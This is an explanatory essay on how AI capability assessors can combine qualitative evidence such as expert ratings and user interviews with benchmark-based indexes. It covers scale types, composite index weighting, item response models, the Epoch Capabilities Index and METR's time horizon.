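# Combining qualitative and unquantified evidence with numerical indicators in AI capability assessment

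## What counts as evidence and as measurement in AI capability assessment

AI capability assessment means finding out which tasks an AI system can complete, how reliably it completes them, and how much it helps its users. Companies assess their own models, and governments, research institutes and customers assess them too. The best-known results are test scores. Assessors usually also have unquantified evidence, such as user interviews or incident reports, which does not always agree with the scores.

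Assessors have no settled way of combining qualitative evidence with numerical indicators. Some would score the qualitative evidence and include it in an index. Others would restrict the index to test results and use the other evidence to limit what people conclude from it. Assessors could also turn all the evidence into a probability, or report separate scales and decide by threshold rules. The choice depends a good deal on what counts as measurement, which psychologists, physicists and philosophers have argued about since the nineteenth century.

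### The evidence an assessor may hold

An indicator is an observation that an assessor takes as a sign of a capability. The common ones are:

- benchmark scores, usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right
- controlled trials, in which some people work with the AI and others without it, and researchers compare the results
- expert ratings, in which specialists place a model's work on a scale
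- staff surveys, for instance on how much faster employees think AI makes them
- interviews, in which users or experts describe in their own words what a model is good and bad at
- incidents, meaning particular cases in which a system did something harmful or unexpected
- observed use, such as logs of what people give the model to do and whether they keep the result

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists a similar range of evidence. It includes benchmarks, human uplift studies (uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or an organisation's output or speed), expert panels, lay interviews, surveys, user feedback, incident forms and the monitoring of public forums for patterns of use. A company may express its risk estimate as a probability distribution, as a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with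 "high" impact, or as a single word such as "critical". Companies must take the information they gathered into account, but the measure on risk estimation has no rule for weighing a user's complaint against a test score.

### Words, missing numbers and missing quantities

Qualitative evidence takes the form of words or categories. Unquantified evidence is evidence to which nobody has given a number, whether or not anyone could. People wrongly use the terms interchangeably. Raw usage logs are unquantified until someone adds up the hours, even though hours are numerical. An interview transcript remains qualitative even after a researcher counts how many of twenty users made the same complaint.

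A separate question is whether the property behind the evidence is quantitative. The Mohs scale, for example, numbers minerals from 1 to 10 according to which can scratch which, and the numbers give only their order. But other methods put hardness on a scale where ratios make sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out, so the limit comes from the scratch test rather than from hardness itself.

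Some properties may be ordered without being quantitative. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, uses the term "heterogeneous orders" for properties whose degrees differ in kind. One prison can be more secure than another, but if the first improvement is higher walls and the next is better-trained guards, there may be no fact about which improvement is larger. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, thought intelligence was like this, and wrote that his scale gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" rather than a measure. AI systems' research skill could well be similar. One model writes working code, a better one also runs experiments, and a better one still picks questions worth studying. These models can be ranked, but it isn't obvious that the differences between them have sizes.

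Michell goes further and holds that, as far as anyone knows, no psychological attribute is a quantity. Psychologists have largely ignored this argument rather than refuted it, according to *What are we really measuring?*, and *Educational assessment without numbers* likewise criticizes textbooks for assuming that traits are quantities and going straight to the statistics. The philosopher Curt Ducasse held the opposite view that if something admits of more and less, nobody ever knows that it is unmeasurable by nature. Michell objects that, on this view, evidence could show that an attribute is measurable but never that it isn't. Whether AI capability is a quantity seems to be an open question, so an assessor who treats it as one is making an assumption, possibly a harmless one.

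### Measurement as a mapping, and four kinds of scale

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, mathematical theories of measurement treat measurement as a mapping from relations in the world to relations among numbers. For example, if f(a) is the number assigned to rod a, a good assignment makes f(a) greater than f(b) exactly when a is longer than b. Addition can also represent a physical operation, since laying rods a and b end to end gives a rod whose number is f(a) + f(b). Nobody knows how to combine two models' capabilities in a corresponding way.

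A relation that holds among numbers need not hold among the things being measured. Water at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 30, even though 60 is twice 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the changes one can make to all their numbers without losing information about the things measured. By his test, a statistic is appropriate for a scale if it still holds after those changes. Each scale in the table also allows the statistics of the scales above it.

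| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics it adds | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | counts, most common class | code numbers for types of incident |
| Ordinal | order | any change that keeps the order | median, percentiles | an expert panel's levels 1 to 5 |
| Interval | order and equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | mean, standard deviation | a capability index estimated from many benchmarks |
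| Ratio | all of these and equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | coefficient of variation | hours a model takes to finish a task |

Interval scales cause the most trouble in AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model from its pattern of benchmark scores, on a scale with an arbitrary origin and unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public index of this type, sets its scale with two anchors, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If three models score 130, 140 and 150 on such a scale, the transformation x′ = 2x − 200, which Stevens allows for interval scales, changes their scores to 60, 80 and 100. The two gaps remain equal, but the ratio of the top score to the bottom one rises from 1.15 to 1.67, so it is meaningless to call the top model "15 percent more capable" than the bottom one. The equal gaps represent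 equal differences in capability only if the statistical model behind the index is right.

The type of scale a benchmark score provides depends on what the score is taken to measure. If it measures the number of tasks solved, it is on a ratio scale, so a model that solves 80 out of 100 tasks has solved twice as many as a model that solves 40. But the same score can at best rank the models by capability, because the second 40 tasks may be far harder than the first 40.

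Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should take means of ordinal numbers, but he granted the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to useful results. The error from averaging grows as the steps on the scale become more unequal, and in bad cases an average can reverse the ranking of two models. The physicist Norman Campbell was stricter and denied that ordering alone counts as measurement. For an assessor, whether to call a rating a measurement matters less than whether the conclusion would hold under every change of numbers that the scale allows.

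### What a score is a sign of

A construct is the property, such as general capability, that an assessment sets out to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced to psychology in 1955, concerns the link between the construct and the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Construct validity is distinct from reliability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that having no leaked questions or wrong answer keys does not make a benchmark sufficient to establish this.

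*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adopts several forms of validity evidence from psychology. A test should cover the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to test. Its scores should correlate with some outside criterion and with tests of related properties, but not with tests of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. If safety is a different property, those benchmarks seem to fail the last condition.

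Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' agreement on a double-checked sample was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages should be read as approximate. The shortage of real-world tasks is still clear despite this imprecision, and it is the main reason to include interviews and observed use as evidence.

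### Reflective and formative indicators

Reflective indicators are effects of the construct they measure. Kruasom (2026) writes this relation as y = Λη + ε in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, where each observed score y is the hidden construct η multiplied by a loading in Λ, plus error ε. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies this approach to AI, treating thousands of language models' answers to benchmark questions as effects of unobserved factors.

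Formative indicators are parts that together define the construct. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which combines education, occupation, income and neighbourhood. *Formative and Reflective Models* explains that influence runs from the indicators to the construct: finishing college raises a person's status even if job, pay and address stay the same, while a promotion at work adds nothing to the person's education. The simplest way to combine formative indicators is a composite index, a single number calculated from them by a stated rule, often as a weighted sum c = w′x.

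Dropping an indicator changes what an index measures if the indicators define the construct, but not if they all reflect one ability. Suppose ten benchmarks all reflect one ability, each with an independent error of 0.10 (as a standard deviation). Their average has a standard error of 0.10/√10, or about 0.032. Without one benchmark, the standard error is 0.10/√9, or about 0.033, so the estimate is slightly noisier but still concerns the same ability. Now suppose an assessor defines usefulness in research as the plain average of coding, experiment design and judgement about results, and a model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The index is 0.70. Without judgement it rises to 0.90, but it no longer measures usefulness in research as the assessor defined it. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox's standard statement of this point: "omitting an indicator is omitting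 a part of the construct".

For reflective indicators, the loss is small only if their errors are independent. If all the benchmarks share a bias, for example because the training data contained similar questions, averaging more of them does not remove it. A noisy interview finding without that bias could be more informative than a tenth benchmark.

Whether indicators reflect a construct or constitute it is partly a decision. In Kruasom's example, technological, managerial and learning capabilities are reflective indicators if they are signs of one general capability, and formative if they are resources that constitute it and cannot replace one another. Statistical fit alone cannot establish which. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, an audit of one such index, acknowledges that its data cannot settle the question for that index. *The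 Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative measurement "measurement by fiat", because some authority decrees what the construct consists of, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) subtitled their defence of it, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, "A Minority Report". The charge of fiat seems fair, but somebody has to decide what a construct like "useful in research" includes, and it is better to do so openly.

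An index also needs a rule for trade-offs among its parts. Compensatory aggregation lets a high value on one indicator make up for a low value on another. Under a plain average, for example, a model that scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two indicators ties with a model that scores 0.6 on both. A rule that takes the lowest value gives the first model 0.3 and the second 0.6.

### The argument for an explicit theory of capability

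Jo and Wilson (2026, first released in 2025) argue in *Position* that all such choices should be stated openly. They treat a benchmark score as evidence for an inference that already presupposes a theory of what capability means. Most AI evaluations tacitly use classical test theory, in which a score is true ability plus random error, so capability is simply the average score. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability, the question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, so two models with equal accuracy can differ in ability. Other theories represent capability as a set of separate skills. A question may require every relevant skill (an AND gate, where no skill makes up for the lack of another) or any one of them (an OR gate, where one skill fully makes up for the lack of another).

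These theories come from the study of people and treat errors as noise. Jo and Wilson object that AI errors are often systematic, because changing the wording, formatting or settings can shift a model's performance.

One study applied four theories to seven open-source language models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Averaging and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. But one model that was equally accurate on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning also rose markedly under a theory in which missing world knowledge could explain some of the failures. This small demonstration suggests that the choice of theory affects the size of gaps and the diagnosis of weaknesses more than the order of models.

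Jo and Wilson consider two replies. Some engineers see benchmarks as quick tools for improving models, and accept vagueness as long as scores correlate with later performance. Jo and Wilson answer that even this use assumes some view of which variation is noise. Others care only about predicting what happens in deployment. Jo and Wilson agree that interpretable scores cannot replace such prediction, and want both. But if prediction is the aim, incidents and observed use are arguably the standard for judging the scores rather than a supplement to them.

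### A model with three conflicting results

A hypothetical model scores 0.80 on a test index that runs from 0 to 1. A panel of experts rates it at level 2 of 5 on loosely specified real work, where nobody has written down what a good answer looks like. Users say in interviews that it is less useful than its scores suggest.

The panel's rating of 2 is ordinal, so it ranks above 1 and below 3, but the distances between them are unknown. The interviews are qualitative and so far unquantified, and they indicate a direction but not a size. Nothing yet shows that equal steps on the index, where the score is 0.80, correspond to equal steps in capability.

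All three results could be correct. A model can do well on well-specified tests and poorly on work that is only half explained, in which case the index and the panel measure different constructs. Alternatively, all three results could reflect one general capability, with at least one of them distorted, perhaps by leaked test questions or by users who prompted the model badly. On this second view, dropping the interviews might only reduce precision, or it might remove the only check on a bias that the tests share. If an assessor wants to know how useful the model is for real work, and counts users' experience as part of usefulness, dropping the interviews changes what the assessment measures.

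## The case for scoring qualitative evidence and including it in the index

An assessor who wants the panel's rating and the interviews to affect the result can score them and include them in the index with the tests. The main reason is that people tend to ignore whatever an index leaves out. For example, readers who copy a number into a chart or a forecast seldom include the warning beside it.

According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing AI research, but they extrapolate trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can finish. The tests of task length leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* likewise warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI has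 taken over. One remedy, proposed in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, is to pick tasks from an actual job and have people regularly rate how well AI does them.

Scoring also lets others check a judgement. If an assessor writes only that experts "had reservations", readers cannot tell how much those reservations affected the verdict. If the assessor reports that the panel gave level 2, describes what level 2 means and gives the panel a weight of 0.3, a second panel can rate the same work and a critic can recalculate the result with another weight. Anthropic publishes a rating-based index of its own research and, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

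A scoring rule fixed in advance applies equally to every model. This matters most when the assessor has a stake in the outcome, as a company does when it assesses its own model. Without a rule, the company could take users' complaints about a competitor's model seriously and explain away complaints about its own, perhaps without noticing. The drawback is that a fixed rule leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as when one model's training data turns out to have contained the test questions.

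### From a definition to a total

The standard guide to building such an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared jointly by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its steps for comparing countries also apply fairly easily to AI models.

The assessor starts by defining the construct and its parts in a framework. For the hypothetical model with three conflicting results, the assessor might define usefulness for real work as performance on both well-specified and loosely specified tasks.

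The assessor next selects the indicators, using the test index for the first part and the panel's rating for the second, and checks that the two are separate pieces of evidence. If the panel has seen the test scores, it may repeat them, and the index would then count the tests twice. The interviews also depend on the test scores, because users described how the model compared with them, so their answers can't be placed on a scale on their own. To include the interviews, the assessor would have to ask a question that doesn't involve that comparison, such as how much of the model's output users kept, and have coders who don't know the test scores rate the answers.

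Normalisation then puts the indicators on the same range. A common formula is (x − min)/(max − min), so level 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. Using the ends of the scale as the minimum and maximum is better than using the lowest and highest scores so far, because a new model then doesn't change the normalised scores of earlier ones.

With weights of 0.7 for the tests and 0.3 for the panel, the index is the weighted arithmetic mean, 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635. In the sensitivity analysis, the assessor repeats the calculation with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion changes.

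The handbook's full list has ten steps, including one for missing data. Missing data would be common in an AI index, because expert panels are expensive and may never rate older or weaker models.

### Why a weight of 0.3 is not 30 percent of the influence

People usually take a weight as a statement of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, objected that an indicator's real influence also depends on how much it varies and on how it correlates with the others. They measured influence by the correlation ratio

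S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

where y is the index and x one of its indicators. S is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if x were held at a fixed value. They applied it to five indexes, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found large differences between the stated weights and the measured influence. In some cases the correlations in the data prevented any set of non-negative weights from producing the influence that the index's developers had announced.

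The effect can be large in AI, where leading models often have similar test scores. Suppose the test index has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the models compared, the normalised panel rating has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The tests contribute (0.7 × 0.05)² = 0.0012 to the variance of the index, and the panel contributes (0.3 × 0.25)² = 0.0056. The panel therefore accounts for 82 percent of the variance with a weight of 0.3. To reduce its share to 30 percent, the assessor would have to lower its weight to about 0.12.

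If the two indicators are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation ratios are 0.64 for the tests and 0.92 for the panel. They add up to more than 1 because the indicators share part of their variation, so the influence can no longer be divided between them in a unique way. A panel can also have too little influence. If it gives almost every model a 3, it has almost no effect on the ranking at any ordinary weight.

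An assessor can divide each indicator by its standard deviation before weighting, which removes the effect of differences in spread but not the effect of correlations between indicators. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. I would rather index makers published the weights alongside each indicator's measured influence, but they rarely do.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

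The arithmetic mean assumes a constant trade-off between the panel level and the test index. A one-level rise on the panel scale adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the combined index, as much as a 0.107 rise in the test index, whether the model moves from level 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. This makes sense only if equal steps on each scale represent equal differences in usefulness.

The weighted geometric mean raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For the hypothetical model it is 0.80^0.7 × 0.25^0.3, or about 0.56. It is still compensatory, but a weak indicator lowers the index more than it would in an arithmetic mean, because the index responds to proportional changes. Raising the panel score from 0.25 to 0.50 increases the index by 23 percent, while raising it from 0.75 to 1.00 increases it by 9 percent. This suits a construct whose parts depend on each other, as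 coding skill is of little use in research without judgement about results.

Proportions require a true zero, but a five-level rating has none. The formula above codes level 1 as 0, so a model at level 1 gets a geometric index of 0 regardless of its test scores. An assessor could just as easily divide the level by 5, which codes level 1 as 0.2 and level 2 as 0.4. The table compares the hypothetical model with a second one that has lower test scores and a better panel rating.

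| Model | Tests | Panel level | Arithmetic, level 1 = 0 | Geometric, level 1 = 0 | Geometric, level 1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 2 | 0.635 | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Second | 0.60 | 3 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.600 |

The first model leads under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it falls just behind with one coding and leads with the other, although the panel's opinion is the same in both. Adding a constant to every panel score never changes a ranking under the arithmetic mean, but stretching the panel scale can, because it works like a larger weight. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default for ratings without a natural zero. An assessor who doesn't want strengths to make up for weaknesses is probably better off setting an explicit minimum level for each part.

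### Estimating the gaps between rating levels

Both means treat the panel's five levels as equally spaced. Psychologists have models that estimate the spacing from data. In the graded-response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, the probability that a piece of work receives level k or higher is

P(rating at least k) = logistic(a(θ − b_k)), with logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b_k is the ability at which a rating of k or higher has a 50% probability, and a determines how sharply ratings depend on ability. The probability of a rating of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher.

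Suppose that a is 2 and that the thresholds for levels 2 to 5 are −1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The gap between the thresholds for levels 2 and 3 is then four times the gap between those for levels 3 and 4. A model with θ = 0 has a 95 percent chance of reaching at least level 2 and a 27 percent chance of reaching at least level 3, so it gets exactly 2 about 68 percent of the time. The ability that best fits a single rating of 2 is θ = −0.5, but any ability from about −1.7 to 0.7 makes that rating at least half as probable as θ = −0.5 does. An assessor who records the rating only as 0.25 leaves out this uncertainty.

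The partial-credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, compares neighbouring levels instead: log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − δ_k, where δ_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. It has no separate slope a, so there are fewer quantities to estimate. If the partial-credit model fits, the sum of an AI model's ratings on a common set of tasks contains all the information about θ in those ratings, which is a statistical justification for adding up ordinal levels.

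These statistical models need far more data than the one rating in the running example. With five levels, each type of task has four thresholds to estimate, plus a slope in the graded-response model. Common rules of thumb are at least ten ratings in each level for a partial-credit model and several hundred rated cases for a graded-response model. Only a few dozen AI models may be worth comparing, but each can produce hundreds of pieces of work. Pieces from the same AI model tend to share its faults, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent cases.

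The formula needs another term to account for how strict each rater is. If s_j is the severity of rater j, it becomes logistic(a(θ − b_k − s_j)). A rater with s = 1 gives the model with θ = 0 at least level 3 only 5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for an average rater. To estimate severity, the assessor must have raters score some of the same work, because otherwise the assessor can't distinguish a strict rater scoring good work from a lenient one scoring poor work. Even with this overlap, the assessor can tell from the ratings only which raters are stricter than others, not whether the whole panel is too harsh. Panels may also become stricter over the years as they get used to better models, which assessors can check by mixing in old work without labelling it.

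An assessor could go further and estimate one θ from the ratings and the test questions together. The data would then determine how much each counts, so the assessor wouldn't have to choose a weight. But a rating with a = 2 carries at most about as much information as five well-targeted test questions with a = 1, so thousands of questions would far outweigh a small panel. This is the right result if the tests and the panel measure the same ability. If loosely specified work is a separate part of usefulness, the assessor needs a separate θ for it and must again choose a weight to combine the two.

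### Where judgement enters in existing AI indexes

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score covers ten domains, each worth 10 percent, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test data. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

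Judgement shaped the test-based score before any testing began. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the framework excludes six physical or sensory domains of the human theory. Someone who counted dexterity as part of intelligence would get a lower figure for the same models. The equal weights are a second judgement, which the paper explains as a way to prioritise breadth. Even with equal weights, the domains contributed unequally to the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5: 19 points came from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing, and none from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

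Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 percent on speed and 0 on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, though it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. GPT-5 scored 0 on memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total score is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of 0, but if its memory storage score were 1 percent, the total would be about 39 percent. Even if Reynolds is right about memory, the geometric mean is hardly an improvement, because a difference too small for any test to detect reliably would change the total by 39 points.

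*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality from ratings more directly. It rates a model at 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain. The average of four cognitive domains makes up half the total score, and a single sensorimotor domain makes up the other half. One step up in the sensorimotor domain adds 0.25 to the total, while one step up in a cognitive domain such as reasoning adds about 0.06. The weights reflect a view that bodily skill is central to cognition, and readers who reject that view can at least see where it affects the score.

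ADeLe uses experts' judgements to describe tasks and scores models on their own results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025) fixed 18 capabilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Several experts contributed to a rubric for each capability, and language models then applied the rubrics to test questions. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated from 0 to above 5 on how much it demands of each capability. Researchers get a model's profile from how often it succeeds at each level of demand.

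The ADeLe Team defends choosing the capabilities in advance by arguing that statistical searches for them give unstable results. Different studies have found one, two or three underlying factors in language models, partly because the set of models keeps changing. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, explains no differences between models, so the analysis does not detect it.

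Choosing in advance relies more on judgement, but researchers can test the result by using it to make predictions. The team predicted whether each of 15 models would solve individual questions, on kinds of task the predictor had not seen. The chance that a solved question received a higher prediction than a failed one ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The team also compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions demand. The match was 40 percent at best and zero for nine benchmarks.

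Predictions check the rubrics as a set, so they don't show that each of the 18 names is right. The team itself found that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as the predictions work. The 15 models are also old by now, and the strongest is OpenAI's o1. Still, the rubrics are better supported than levels that experts assign to models directly, as they do for the OECD AI Capability Indicators.

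The Anthropic R&D Automation Index relies on ratings of how work gets done, using a scale from Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. At level 0 AI adds nothing, at level 3 it does large chunks of a task under close human direction, at level 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, and at level 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on this scale. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both the Mint article and Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* report that more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

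Scoring the work requires judgement about which tasks to list, where to draw the boundary between levels, and what unit to measure work in. Someone has to decide whether an engineer who corrected Claude four times was directing it closely (level 3) or supervising it (level 4). If much of the work sat just below that boundary in February, a small improvement could have moved a large share across it. Similarly, if AI leads four out of ten tasks, but those four take up a tenth of the staff's hours, its share is 40 percent by tasks and 10 percent by hours.

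Anthropic's figure of 26 percent, the share of work at level 4 or above, has one advantage over an average of ratings because it depends only on the order of the levels, not the distances between them. However, it does not change when work progresses within a level or from level 1 to level 2.

### The objection that weights are arbitrary

Critics of composite indexes say that the weights are arbitrary, so whoever picks them determines the result. One reply is that an assessor can base the weights on something outside the index. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes benchmark-based indexes for six fields of work, which weight each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. Legal knowledge gets 30 percent of the legal index, and handling long documents gets 10 percent. But how often a capability appears doesn't show how much it matters. Avoiding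 fabrication has a weight of 15 percent in law and 10 percent in healthcare, and a hospital might reasonably reverse those weights because a fabrication in healthcare could be a wrong drug dose.

The other reply is that sensitivity analysis can show whether the choice of weights matters in a given case. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) illustrates the method, though it scores countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI rather than AI capability. Moving its two largest weights by 5 percentage points left the rank correlation with the original above 0.99 and moved at most two jurisdictions to another tier. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995. An extreme redistribution moved ten jurisdictions to another tier, although the correlation was still 0.957. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean gave a correlation of 0.982, with an average shift of about one place.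 The ranking's broad order therefore doesn't depend on the choice of weights, though exact places mean little. Research on prediction has also often found that equal weights do about as well as elaborate ones.

Rankings are this stable mainly when the indicators agree, but qualitative evidence is most valuable when it disagrees with the tests. In the comparison of two models above, the first leads under the arithmetic mean if the panel's weight is below 0.44. Under the geometric mean, with level 1 coded as 0, it leads only if the weight is below 0.29. The first model therefore leads under both rules at a weight of 0.2, and the second leads under both at 0.5. At 0.35 the two rules disagree, and the choice between them depends on whether strong test results can make up for poor performance on loosely specified work in the job the model is meant to do.

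## The case for a numerical index whose reading other evidence limits

An assessor who doesn't want to choose a weight for the panel's rating can keep it out of the index. The index then contains only test results, and the panel's rating, the interviews and any incident reports limit what anyone may conclude from the number. For the hypothetical model, the assessor would report 0.80 on well-specified tasks and add that the score probably overstates how useful the model is for other work.

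The main argument for this approach is that a number from one kind of data has a known meaning. A score of 0.80 on a set of tests predicts how the model would do on more questions of the same kind, and anyone can check the prediction by running them. The weighted mean of 0.635 from the tests and the panel doesn't support so definite a prediction, because a model with 0.91 on the tests and the panel's lowest level would get about the same mean, as would one with 0.59 and level 4.

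A purely numerical index also keeps changes in the raters from affecting the trend. If a panel becomes stricter over the years, an index that includes its ratings could flatten while the models improve as fast as before. The interviews indicate a direction but no size, so an assessor who scores them has to invent an amount, which isn't necessary if the finding is used only as a bound on how the index is read.

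### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The ECI uses benchmark scores alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, puts models and benchmarks on one scale with a statistical model similar to item response theory. For model m and benchmark b,

expected score = logistic(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. Scores close to 0 or 100 percent separate models poorly. At 95 percent, one more percentage point represents about five times as much capability as it does at 50 percent.

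Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale when some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model 1 scores 73 percent on it and model 2 scores 88 percent, which puts their capabilities at 1 and 2. Both also take a harder benchmark, B, and score 27 and 50 percent. Those results fit only if B has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Model 3 has taken only B, where it scores 73 percent, so its capability is 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95 percent on A. An assessor can therefore compare model 3 with models that have never taken B.

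Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI estimates all the values together, using 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. A model's index value can therefore shift slightly when new data arrive about other models.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. The predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every C and D, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two anchor values by convention, 130 and 150. If model 1 in the example were at 130 and model 3 at 150, model 2 would be at 140.

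Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct, because stretching the upper part of the capability scale and bending the benchmark curves to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged. No benchmark result can therefore show which version has the right intervals. The logistic curve is a sensible convention because it is simple. The order of the models and their expected scores on each benchmark don't depend on this convention, but any claim that progress has sped up depends on it.

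### What the ECI cannot contain

Epoch AI accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1 for the ECI, which excludes ratings such as those of WebDev Arena, where users vote between two models' work. An assessor could put a panel's levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but each new benchmark also adds two unknowns, its slope and its difficulty. If only one model has a panel rating, some difficulty will fit that rating whatever the model's capability is. With two rated models, some slope and difficulty will fit both ratings exactly, as long as the more capable model got the higher one. Ratings begin to affect the capability estimates only when a third model has one, so an incident report or a set of interviews about a single model can't enter the ECI.

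Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their field. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. It has no similar remedy when developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) seem to do this more, so the ECI may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

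The single number may not measure general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that when researchers extract one dominant factor from the scores of open models, it appears to be largely a proxy for model size. Developers can already look up a model's size, and a factor that mostly tracks it may miss differences in skill between models of equal size. It may still be a rough guide to capability, since larger models are usually more capable. The thesis instead uses a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method that extracts capabilities from the scores without allowing for such error.

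### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in a more familiar unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

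P(success) = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.7, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work by itself. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

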